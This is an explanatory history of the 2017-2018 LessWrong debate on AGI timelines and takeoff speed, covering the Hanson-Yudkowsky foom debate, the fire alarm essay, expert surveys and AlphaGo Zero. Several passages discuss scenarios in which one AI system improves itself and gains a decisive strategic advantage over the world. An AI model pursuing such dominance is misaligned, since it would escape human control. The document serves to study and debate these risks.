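# The AI timelines and takeoff debate on LessWrong, 2017 to 2018

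## What were people on LessWrong arguing about in 2017 and 2018?

Between October 2017 and the end of 2018, writers on LessWrong, an internet forum about human reasoning and the future of AI, argued over how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive and whether it would come gradually or suddenly. AGI means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans do. Nobody had built such a system. The best programs of 2017 could beat any human at the board game Go or translate a web page passably, but none could do both.

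Most participants assumed that AGI was possible and could be catastrophic if its builders failed to give it the right aims. They disagreed about how much warning there would be. If weaker systems transform the economy first, people can watch those systems fail and improve their methods before the stakes become extreme. If AGI arrives without that earlier transformation, researchers have to finish the safety work before they have seen the kind of machine it is meant for. People also worried that a sudden jump in AI capability might leave one company, government or machine far more powerful than everyone else.

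Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that takeoff would be sudden, was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does mathematical work on AI safety. His longest-standing opponent on this question, Robin Hanson, was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University in Virginia and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, expected takeoff to be gradual but still fast. Katja Grace ran AI Impacts, a small research project that checked claims about AI against surveys and the history of technology.

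### When, how fast and how suddenly

On LessWrong, "timelines" are estimates of when AGI will arrive. They are best given as probabilities by year, because a single date doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to far exceeding human ability. People often confused the question of how long a takeoff lasts with the question of whether it contains a sharp break with what came before.

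Suppose that AI can do 1 percent of the world's office work this year and that the share doubles annually, reaching 64 percent after six years. That is very fast, but someone could have predicted it by extending the trend from the first few years. Now suppose instead that the share rises by one percentage point a year, reaching 6 percent after five years, and that one new system then raises it to 64 percent in the sixth. Both scenarios start and end at the same levels on the same dates, but only the second includes a discontinuity, which is a single advance that puts a measure of progress far above its past trend. AI Impacts measures such jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, and this one would be 57 years. Delaying either scenario by thirty years would change the timeline but not whether there was a discontinuity.

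*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a later LessWrong essay, uses guns and aircraft as historical examples of gradual and sudden progress. Gunsmiths moved from the arquebus to the musket to the rifle through many small inventions, and although the pace rose steeply during the industrial revolution, there was no single leap. Powered flight went from impossible to possible within a few years, partly because so few people were working on it and partly because there is little middle ground between flying and not flying.

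The terms "fast" and "slow" can be misleading. Christiano defined "slow takeoff" by the growth of world output, and it would be quick by any ordinary standard.

"Foom" was Yudkowsky and Hanson's word for the extreme case in which one AI system quickly becomes more capable than the rest of the world combined. The usual proposed mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next. A "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead large enough for one group or system to dominate the world. A foom would produce such a lead, but smooth growth might too if it were fast enough. If ability doubles every year, a project one year ahead of its rivals is twice as capable as they are, but if it doubles every month, the same project is about four thousand times as capable.

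### The 2008 debate

Much of this vocabulary goes back to late 2008, when Yudkowsky and Hanson argued for weeks on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a live debate they held in 2011.

Yudkowsky argued that, in the history of life so far, improvers of roughly constant power had made better and better products. Natural selection produced cats and beavers, but they did not improve natural selection, although rare changes such as sex did alter how it works. Humans produced science, but scientists have not so far redesigned the human brain. An AI that understood its own design could break this pattern by improving itself. The process would die out if its first changes yielded too little to support further ones, but above some threshold each round would make the next one easier. *Will AI undergo discontinuous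 progress?* quotes a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky called a smooth course between these outcomes unlikely, because it would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

Yudkowsky also had to explain how a small team could reach the threshold before everyone else. He held that intelligence is mostly "architecture", the machinery for learning (knowing to look for causes, for instance), and only to a small degree a stock of learned facts. He thought architecture depended mostly on a few deep insights, which a small team could have. At the 2011 debate he described the scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". In it, a programming team adds some new ideas to the published ones, works in private for a while, and ends up with a program able to rewrite itself.

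Hanson's reply began with an imaginary firm called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve those same tools, in private, until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had any chance. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and assembled a skilled team to do it. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and working hypertext. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed, without having become radically productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team. He wrote that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights that build up across a large community of makers and users, and he expected the same of machine intelligence.

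The example drew on an economist's picture of growth, in which dozens of factors usually feed one another and together produce steady exponential growth with rare accelerations. Hanson counted three accelerations in the human past: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The first humans displaced their rivals almost entirely. The first farmers displaced their neighbours perhaps half the time, and were copied by them the other half. The first industrial regions gained a modest edge and still needed to trade with everyone else. Hanson attributed this shrinking advantage mainly to information leaking more easily, which lets followers copy leaders. Yudkowsky answered in 2011 that AI projects were not much like firms in an economy, because they wrote their own code and took little from one another. He compared them to separate species, which share genes only among themselves.

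The sharpest exchange in the Hanson and Yudkowsky volume is about diminishing returns. Yudkowsky pointed out that the human brain evolved haphazardly, that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and that people waste most of their thinking on red herrings. He argued that an AI could go well past the human level just by correcting such flaws. Hanson agreed that better designs must exist, but he didn't think this showed how hard they would be to find. He said he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

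Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected rapid change. Hanson's growth forecast, which Yudkowsky attacked as too mechanical, had the world economy doubling about once a month after the next great transition. Hanson read Yudkowsky as predicting about sixty doublings of one system's capacity within a week. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that it might take years to bring an AI to the critical point and that his argument would still hold if the foom lasted two years. They disagreed mainly about locality, meaning whether the surge would happen inside one project or across an economy. By 2011 Hanson was willing to say that the basement scenario had a small chance of happening and that somebody should be working on it.

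The evidence on both sides was thin. Engelbart's failure is a single case, and Yudkowsky had a fair answer to it, since better office software does not redesign its users' minds. But Yudkowsky's best precedent for runaway improvement, the leap from apes to humans, is also a single case, and evolution is very different from a software project. Each man chose the part of history that suited his theory, and no AI system in 2008 was good enough to test either theory. In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered Go without studying human games, and both men soon brought it into their debate.

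### The forum's return

They could have that argument in one place because LessWrong had just been revived. Yudkowsky had founded it in 2009 as a community site when he moved from Overcoming Bias. *A Brief History of LessWrong* dates its steady decline to 2015 and 2016, but the trouble had started earlier. According to the wiki of the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Yudkowsky turned to writing fan fiction around 2013, and the site's other leading writer, Scott Alexander, took most of his work to his own blog, Slate Star Codex. Other good writers left for Facebook and Tumblr, and newcomers increasingly found only other newcomers. The software was an ageing copy of Reddit's code with poor defences against vote manipulation, and nobody had both the authority and the time to repair it. *Leaving beta*, a 2018 post by the long-time user Vaniver, recalls that old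 regulars agreed the site felt like a ghost town. At one point the plan was to freeze it as a static archive.

Vaniver recruited Oliver Habryka, who did most of the work on a replacement, LessWrong 2.0. Their notice *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* said that anyone could create an account from 20 September 2017, and Vaniver (2017) announced the opening that day in *LW 2.0 open beta live*. Veteran users of the old site still had to approve the move. *LW migration announcement* reports that of 376 eligible users, 102 voted to move and 15 to archive. The team switched the lesswrong.com address to the new site on 22 March 2018. Where the relaunch is dated to late 2017, the date refers to the beta, which was already running when the main arguments over AGI began.

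Habryka complained that people had excellent discussions on Facebook and forgot them within a week, because old threads were hard to find and harder to cite. He designed the new site to keep arguments where later writers could build on them. A post would appear first on its author's page, and a moderator or an established user could then promote it to the front page. Moderators would pick about three posts a week for a featured list. At the start, a user's vote counted for the base-5 logarithm of their "karma", the running total of votes they had received, so someone with 25 points cast a vote worth 2 and someone with 3,125 points cast a vote worth 5. The system gave more influence to users with standing in the community, which helped with quality but also gave established opinions an advantage.

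Authors could keep publishing elsewhere and either republish their pieces on LessWrong or link to them there, so that the whole community could comment in one place. Ben Pace, another member of the team, turned a Facebook discussion among Yudkowsky and several others into a LessWrong post. In October 2017 MIRI published Yudkowsky's essay on why no "fire alarm" would announce AGI on its own blog, and its newsletter sent readers to LessWrong 2.0 to discuss it. Later that month Yudkowsky's post on AlphaGo Zero appeared on the forum. Hanson's reply followed a day later, and he also published it on Overcoming Bias. Christiano published "Takeoff speeds" on his personal blog in February 2018, and LessWrong users discussed it on the forum.

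The same team then built a second, more selective site for technical work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. The EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry dates the beta to 10 July 2018. Only researchers invited by the administrators could post or comment there, according to *Announcing AlignmentForum.org beta*. Everything they wrote also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could reply, and administrators could copy good comments from non-members to the new site. Habryka (2018) announced the official launch on 29 October in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*. The site replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI had built for research on one subject, the mathematical theory of idealised agents. The developers wanted to bring researchers with other approaches into the same discussion.

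The developers asked the people they had invited to the beta what they wanted to read. Among the 34 who answered, ordinary AGI forecasting tied for last place out of eight kinds of content. On average, they wanted roughly one such post every three or four months. Arguments about timelines and takeoff mostly took place publicly, on LessWrong itself.

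## Would anyone know that AGI was close?

In 2017 many AI researchers said that safety work could wait until AGI was nearer. Yudkowsky replied in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (13 October 2017) that nothing short of a working AGI would get people to agree that it was near, so anyone who waited for an agreed sign would start too late. He used "fire alarm" to mean a signal that makes danger common knowledge (everyone knows of it, knows that everyone else knows, and so on), so that people can act without fear of looking foolish.

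### The smoke experiment

The idea came from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while the experimenters let white smoke into the room through a vent. Seventy-five percent of the students who sat alone reported the smoke, but only 10 percent did when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

Latané and Darley also ran eight groups of three students with no actors. If each student had behaved as people did alone, the chance of all three keeping quiet would have been 0.25 cubed, or less than 2 percent. But nobody reported the smoke in five of the eight groups. In a comment on *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace's 2021 reply to Yudkowsky, a reader quoted the original paper's finding that only 3 of the 24 students reported the smoke, and only one of them did so in the first four minutes.

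Yudkowsky argued that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person acts calm while checking on the others, who are acting calm too. He pointed out that a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. People leave anyway, because the alarm makes leaving socially acceptable. Latané and Darley preferred the explanation that the students took one another's calm as evidence that the smoke was harmless. The difference matters for AI because embarrassed people need something that makes concern respectable, while better evidence may be enough for people who have misjudged the danger.

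Later research supports the general effect but suggests it is smaller. *The Bystander-Effect*, a 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people. The presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, and by less when people saw the situation as dangerous. The effect was also weaker when the bystanders were ordinary participants than when they were actors playing passive. A study of video from real public fights, which the podcast Skeptoid quotes, found that somebody usually stepped in, and that this was more likely in busier places. None of these results is about smoke, and a reader of Grace's essay who searched for a replication of the smoke study found none. The smoke experiment is good evidence that the presence of others can suppress a reaction to danger, but much weaker evidence that a whole profession will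 fail to react for decades.

### Five reasons against waiting

Yudkowsky first argued that even a distant danger can call for work now. He borrowed an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start preparing at once. Someone who had good reasons to begin later would have a schedule of what to start and when. Yudkowsky saw no such schedule for AGI and concluded that people were procrastinating.

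He then cited forecasts by inventors. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argued that not knowing how to build something feels much the same whether it is fifty years away or two, not that inventions forecast to be fifty years away usually arrive in two.

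Wright and Fermi were also better informed than almost anyone else. The people who know most determine when an invention arrives, but everyone else estimates the date from average knowledge. A physicist outside Fermi's project could have thought nuclear energy was decades away when the reactor was already running in a Chicago squash court. Most AI researchers would likewise not know what the leading project had worked out.

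Researchers also tend to judge how hard a problem is by the tools they have now. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how long it takes for something the whole field can barely do with neural networks to become a week's work for one graduate student. The most common answer was five years. But companies pay leading engineers to work on whatever is still hard, so their work will feel hard to them until AGI is built.

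Yudkowsky's last argument was that most confident forecasts were not based on a model of progress. At one conference, a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that could put away clean dishes without breaking any. The other said that no program would score 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Programs at the time scored between 50 and 60 percent.

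The Winograd forecast was narrowly correct. Its two years ended around the end of 2018, and OpenAI's language model GPT-2 scored about 71 percent in February 2019. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi et al., 2019) reported 90 percent before the end of that year. An expert had correctly predicted the limits of AI on one narrow test two years ahead, which is about as far ahead as Yudkowsky thought anyone could predict. The result doesn't support confident claims about what AI will be unable to do in thirty years.

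Yudkowsky expected signs that AGI was close, but thought people would be able to argue every one of them away. Some people had once believed that a program would need something like general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. When Deep Blue did it in 1997 with specialised methods, the main lesson was that chess was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo's victories at Go meant more, because its methods were more general, but he admitted nobody knew whether they meant AGI was ten years away.

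He offered readers a way to test why they hesitate to act. A reader might think that AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within some number of years, and feel that this is too uncertain to act on. He asked that reader to imagine that everyone on Earth gives the same estimate and agrees on what to do about it. If acting then feels easy, uncertainty about the date was not what held the reader back.

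### A survey with two answers

Yudkowsky's other evidence that experts were guessing was a 2016 survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, published in 2017 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. They asked most of the respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked a random subset the same question about every occupation.

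The averaged forecasts reached 50 percent after 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations. (Yudkowsky gave 44 and 121.) Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50 percent. The figures are therefore not the medians of people's answers, although readers often assume they are.

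The two answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine that can do every task can do every job made up of those tasks. Yudkowsky thought that respondents had no real estimate and were giving the answer that seemed socially appropriate. A commenter suggested that the order of the questions was the cause. Respondents had already dated the automation of several particular jobs before they were asked about all occupations, and would have wanted the final date to be later than those. Another commenter confirmed this order. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that, just before the final question, respondents also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when that would happen.

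Question order probably explains part of the gap. In another odd result, respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, but expected automating the job of an AI researcher to take 109 years. Asking about a familiar job seems to make people think of obstacles that they overlook when asked about tasks in general. The commenter's explanation weakens Yudkowsky's claim about social pressure but not his more important point, because no one can use an estimate that changes by 77 years with the wording to decide when to start work.

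### The twenty-sided die

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, replied with an example in which a forecaster makes no mistake and still gets no warning. Someone rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Each roll has a 1 in 20 chance of success, so the expected wait is 20 rolls. Earlier failures don't change the odds, so the expected wait is still 20 rolls just before the roll that succeeds.

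If each roll stands for a year of research, a rational forecaster could say "about twenty years" every year until AGI arrived. The late forecasts by Wright and Fermi therefore need not be signs of bias. An expected wait of twenty years is also little comfort, because the chance of rolling a 1 is 5 percent on the next roll, about 40 percent within ten rolls and 64 percent within twenty.

The comparison fails if you learn something about the odds from a year of research. Suppose you don't know whether the die has 20 sides or 100, and at first think both equally likely. The expected wait is then 60 rolls. After 20 rolls without a 1, the chance that you have the 20-sided die falls from 50 to about 30 percent, and the expected wait rises to about 76. Discoveries can also shorten the expected wait. A commenter on *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models*, a reply to Yudkowsky by the blogger Zvi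 Mowshowitz, wrote that if a failed prediction of progress makes you think AGI is further away, an impressive success has to make you think it is closer.

Garrabrant's die example shows that people can reason well and still get no warning. It doesn't show that AI research is like the die, and in 2017 people could already measure some progress from year to year.

### Objections to the essay

Sarah Constantin, who worked on applications of AI, replied that she thought AGI was further away than Yudkowsky did. On many tests, performance had risen in proportion to computing power, so she doubted that better algorithms had contributed much. AI systems were very bad at applying what they learned on one problem to another. She expected general intelligence to need models of the world and new theory, beyond the pattern recognition of existing neural networks. She was confident that AGI would not arrive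 within five to ten years using only ideas published by 2017. New papers disappointed her about as often as they impressed her, which she took as evidence against anyone having a large secret lead.

Constantin gave the sort of reasons Yudkowsky had asked for, though she admitted that her numerical estimates contradicted one another. Another commenter questioned her confidence by pointing out that spreading 95 percent of the probability evenly over the next century already gives almost 10 percent to the next ten years, so a lower figure needs positive evidence. Her remark about weak transfer between tasks has held up worst, since one language model can now write programs, translate and prove theorems.

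Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, objected to the historical cases. A few famous mistakes, picked because they were mistakes, can't show how often experts are wrong. Some of them may not even be mistakes. If Fermi gave a chain reaction a 10 percent chance, the fact that it happened doesn't show he was badly wrong, because such events should happen one time in ten. A few examples are enough to support Yudkowsky's weaker claim, that an expert can be close to success without knowing it. But his stronger claim, that people can rarely predict the timing of an invention more than a year or two ahead, requires counting successes as well as failures, which he didn't do.

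In her 2021 essay, Grace questioned the fire alarm analogy itself. She pointed to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a person sitting among actors didn't move even though an alarm was ringing. She thought real alarms work by waking people up, making an unbearable noise, giving people an excuse to check for fire, and bringing in officials who order everyone out. Most of these can work gradually, without a single moment when everybody agrees.

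Grace argued that societies usually respond to danger gradually too. A few people worry early despite some embarrassment, and others join them as evidence builds up. Worry about the ozone layer had spread among scientists before a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences led to bans on the chemicals responsible. Biologists became concerned about recombinant DNA in much the same way. Grace agreed that fear of embarrassment makes people too relaxed, but she thought they should correct for that bias and keep following the evidence.

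One reader answered that the response to Covid-19 refuted Grace, since governments had plenty of ambiguous evidence and most acted late. That is too strong, because they did still act. But Grace's best examples are dangers that left years for debate and correction, and she conceded that the ordinary process did not look obviously adequate for AI.

### Forecasts then and since

The explicit forecasts of 2017 and 2018 varied widely. The law professor Ryan Calo put human-level AI "somewhere between a century and infinity away" and cited an overwhelming scientific consensus. The economist David Friedman disputed this in Cato Unbound's *Predictions Aren't Very Reliable, Including about AI* (2018). He recalled that before AlphaGo, the consensus was that AI was at least five to ten years from beating a human Go champion. Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come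 towards human ability in twenty years. A typical answer was 5 to 10 percent, and at that pace the rest would take two to four centuries.

In late 2018 Tobias Baumann argued on the EA Forum that AGI had at most a 1 to 2 percent chance of arriving within ten years. He saw no breakthrough since 2016 comparable to AlphaGo, and said that if AGI were close he would expect such results all the time. He also rejected the argument that ignorance justifies a figure like 10 percent. If ten unrelated upheavals each had a 10 percent chance of happening in a decade, there would be a 65 percent chance of at least one per decade, and upheavals have been rarer than that. A commenter replied that people have good data on wars and financial crises, whereas expert forecasts of AGI shifted by about 75 years depending on how the question was worded. Baumann's ten years end in 2028. His example of a real breakthrough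 was a system that transfers skills between very different domains. General-purpose language models have since done that, so the evidence he asked for now points towards shorter timelines.

Surveys of specialists gave dates around the middle of the century. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* summarises a poll by the AI professor Toby Walsh. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a poll of people at three AI conferences in 2018. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a survey from late 2019, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares the 2016 survey with rounds in 2022 and 2023.

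| Year of poll | Respondents | What AI can do | Year with a 50 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Machine learning researchers | Every task | 2061 |
| 2016 | Machine learning researchers | Every occupation | 2138 |
| 2017 | AI experts | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 |
| 2018 | Conference attendees | 90 percent of paid tasks | 2043 |
| 2019 | AI and machine learning researchers | Every or almost every task | 2060 |
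| 2022 | AI researchers | Every task | 2060 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | Every occupation | 2164 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Every task | 2047 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Every occupation | 2116 |

The milestones differ, so only rows with the same wording are directly comparable. The expected date for AI to do every task hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two rounds, in late 2022. It could already write high-school essays, which the researchers polled in 2016 had expected AI to do by 2026.

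The 50 percent dates alone don't show how unsure the researchers were. In 2023 their combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be able to do every task by 2027, twenty years before the 50 percent date. Some forecasters expect much faster change than the surveys suggest. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin recursively improving itself within two to ten years.

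### Public alarm without an agreed sign

Yudkowsky's main prediction was that no sign before AGI would produce general agreement that it was near. So far it has held. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists milestones that people had once proposed as signs, including victory at Go, passing a Turing test and making art. AI has reached all these milestones without producing that agreement. Yudkowsky imagined sceptics shortly before AGI pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI now does both, and forecasters still disagree about how far off AGI is.

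The AI Futures Project, for example, is in an open dispute with *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts much slower AI progress from the same evidence. The AI Futures forecasters think that self-improvement will overturn the paper's calculations about what AI cannot do.

Yudkowsky's predictions about public alarm were less accurate. He predicted that prestigious heads of major AI groups would still be writing articles against worrying about human extinction. But in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He also expected any general panic to be a coincidence, perhaps set off by a Hollywood film. Much of the actual concern instead followed the release of ChatGPT, a real advance in AI. That concern grew much as Grace had described, with some people speaking early and others finding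 it easier to join them.

Warning early that AGI was close could still be embarrassing. In April 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, one forum user published *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*. The user soon retracted the post and apologised for its rash call to action, but stood by its estimate of the chance of AGI.

Yudkowsky's essay gave no date for AGI, so it can't be scored as a forecast. He later summed up his reply to the forecaster Ajeya Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know", and added that if he had to name a direction, her timelines were too long. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that he has made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions about technology at each stage of his career. That is a reason to be wary of any date he gives, but it doesn't count against the essay's argument that other people's dates are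 unreliable too.

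## Did AlphaGo Zero and the history of technology point to sudden jumps?

On 18 October 2017, five days after Yudkowsky published his essay on fire alarms, the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had become stronger at Go than any earlier player, human or machine. Yudkowsky thought the result favoured his side of the 2008 debate, but Hanson thought they could learn very little from it. AI Impacts approached the same disagreement by checking how often technologies of any kind have leapt far ahead of their past trends.

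### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Earlier versions of AlphaGo trained on human games before playing against themselves. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and played random moves at first. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses the network to look ahead. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, each following a line of play. The search favours moves that have turned out well so far, or that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates its averages for the moves that led there. The program then chooses its move according to how often the search visited each option.

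The search usually chooses better moves than the network's first guess, so the network can learn from it. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights, where p is the network's move probabilities, π is the search's, v is the predicted result and z is the actual result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss). The first term falls as the network gets better at predicting winners, and the second falls as its first guesses get closer to the search's choices. The better network then makes the next search stronger. Yudkowsky compared this to Christiano's "capability amplification" proposal, in which an AI learns to do quickly what it could previously do only with much more computation.

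AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. AlphaGo Lee had trained for months before it beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. After 72 hours and 4.9 million practice games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, and it won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. The program rediscovered many standard human opening sequences and later dropped some for variations of its own. It was surprisingly slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things human beginners learn.

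### What the four chips were for

Yudkowsky's post begins by noting that AlphaGo Zero uses 4 TPUs, Google's chips for running neural networks. That is true of the machine that played the matches, which was more efficient than AlphaGo Lee, which had needed 48. Training took far more hardware. Silver and colleagues report using 64 graphics processors and 19 servers to adjust the network, but they don't say how many machines played the practice games.

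*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates the number of machines from the published figures. If a game lasts 211 moves and each move takes 0.4 seconds, 4.9 million games take about 414 million seconds. Finishing them in three days (259,200 seconds) required about 1,595 machines, or 6,380 TPUs, at a rental cost of about $3 million. The true number could be lower, because the calculation assumes that each machine played only one game at a time. But the scale is plausible, since DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate practice games for the program's successor, AlphaZero, according to the Chess Programming Wiki.

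On this estimate, a single four-chip machine would have needed about 13 years to play the same games. Training took only three days as much because of Google's data centres as because of the algorithm. This doesn't weaken Yudkowsky's argument that a simple design can beat a complicated one, but it doesn't support his older picture of a small team in a basement. He acknowledged that access to TPUs might be one reason nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero.

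### Yudkowsky's case and Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero went against what Hanson's theory predicted. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than architecture, yet the program played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson had also expected a capable system to need parts from many companies, but one laboratory pulled far ahead with a simpler design than before. Yudkowsky added that Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far beyond human ability in two years, without any AI redesigning itself. He said he would have lost money betting against that speed, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

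DeepMind's tests support him on architecture. Switching to a newer kind of network, called a residual network, added over 600 Elo points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. A 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games. Dropping human knowledge seems to have mattered less. AlphaGo Master, which had essentially the same design as AlphaGo Zero but learned from human games first, was already 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human knowledge, added another 327. The residual network came from published research on image recognition, which fits Hanson's view that useful ideas spread between groups.

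Hanson replied that the disputed question was whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had many simple tools that beat humans at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero a welcome addition but saw no reason to think it was the last tool anyone would need. Programmers solve most problems by combining simple tools in very complicated ways, and most of their effort goes into managing the complications. If broad intelligence is like that, finding one more tool would not give anyone a decisive lead.

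Some readers thought Hanson was dismissing the evidence too easily. One pointed out that AlphaGo Zero had improved by removing the complicated details that Hanson expected to matter. Hanson replied that a large terrorist attack is some evidence that attacks are becoming more common, but each day without one is evidence that they are not, and the whole record may show no change. Applying this reasoning to AI requires a count of failed or disappointing projects, which neither man had.

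A reader asked what evidence would change the minds of people who agreed with Hanson. One of them named a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, or a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated. AlphaGo Zero might be part of such a record, but it was only one example. Another reader counted it as the third or fourth example, after similar networks succeeded at recognising images and playing Atari games. A commenter said that if researchers worked hard on networks that rewrite themselves and saw little improvement, that would be evidence against foom.

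DeepMind's *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reported in December that AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, had reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. This extended the earlier result a little, but all three games have fixed rules and let both players see the whole board. A program can simulate them perfectly and play itself millions of times, while nobody can simulate a company or a war that way.

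Language models are better evidence, because one model can do many kinds of work. They have become much more capable mainly through more computation, more data and better training, while their basic design has stayed fairly simple. That counts against Hanson's expectation that a broadly capable AI would need a huge number of specialised parts. Hanson had also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains. In 2022, Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* judged that this had become less likely because machine learning had advanced much faster than uploading.

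But language models learned mainly from human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without. Yudkowsky had predicted that his opponents would fall back on claiming that AI could not absorb such knowledge quickly, and his view on that point has held up well. The models give less support to his expectation that one project would get far ahead of the others, since several companies have built comparable systems with similar methods.

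### AI Impacts' answer to the arguments for a jump

Grace found the debate disappointing because hardly anyone changed their mind and many of the arguments existed only in private conversations. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018) she introduced a written collection of the arguments, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), and asked readers to send in any she had missed. She found none of them compelling, but suspected she was overlooking something because many people who had thought about the question disagreed with her. Yudkowsky disagreed too, but said the collection had raised the level of the debate.

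AI Impacts held that jumps of more than about ten years' progress at the previous rate were rare on measures people naturally care about, and had verified around five at that point. Someone who expected a jump at AGI therefore needed a reason to think AGI was unusual.

AlphaZero was one possible reason to expect sudden jumps. AI Impacts accepted that it might be a jump in the ability to play several games with one system, but asked whether anyone had been trying hard to improve on that measure. If few people had, a large gain would not be surprising. One jump among many areas of AI research would also be little evidence of where the next would come. This answer was provisional because AI Impacts had not checked the AlphaZero data.

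Another argument was that a new technology can "start high". The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build a tiny one first. AGI might likewise begin with a high score on some measure that had always been zero. AI Impacts replied that if the new ability were important, it would also cause a jump in an older, broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and such jumps are rare. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because someone who expects AGI to be exceptional will expect it to cause jumps in the broad measures too.

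A third argument was that gradual progress can cross a threshold, as when a boat that improves slightly each year may suddenly be able to reach the next island. AI Impacts answered with a thought experiment. Suppose guns fire at 100 metres per second, and one that fires at just over 500 would be a hundred times more useful than one that fires at just under 500. Manufacturers will then pay almost a hundred times as much to produce the faster gun. When they succeed, the speed of guns jumps, but the value a buyer gets for each dollar hardly changes, because the gun is so expensive.

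That reasoning requires people to know about the threshold and be able to get closer to it by spending money. Neither condition held for long with nuclear weapons. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that a few years before they were used, most physicists did not think they were possible.

### Ten large jumps

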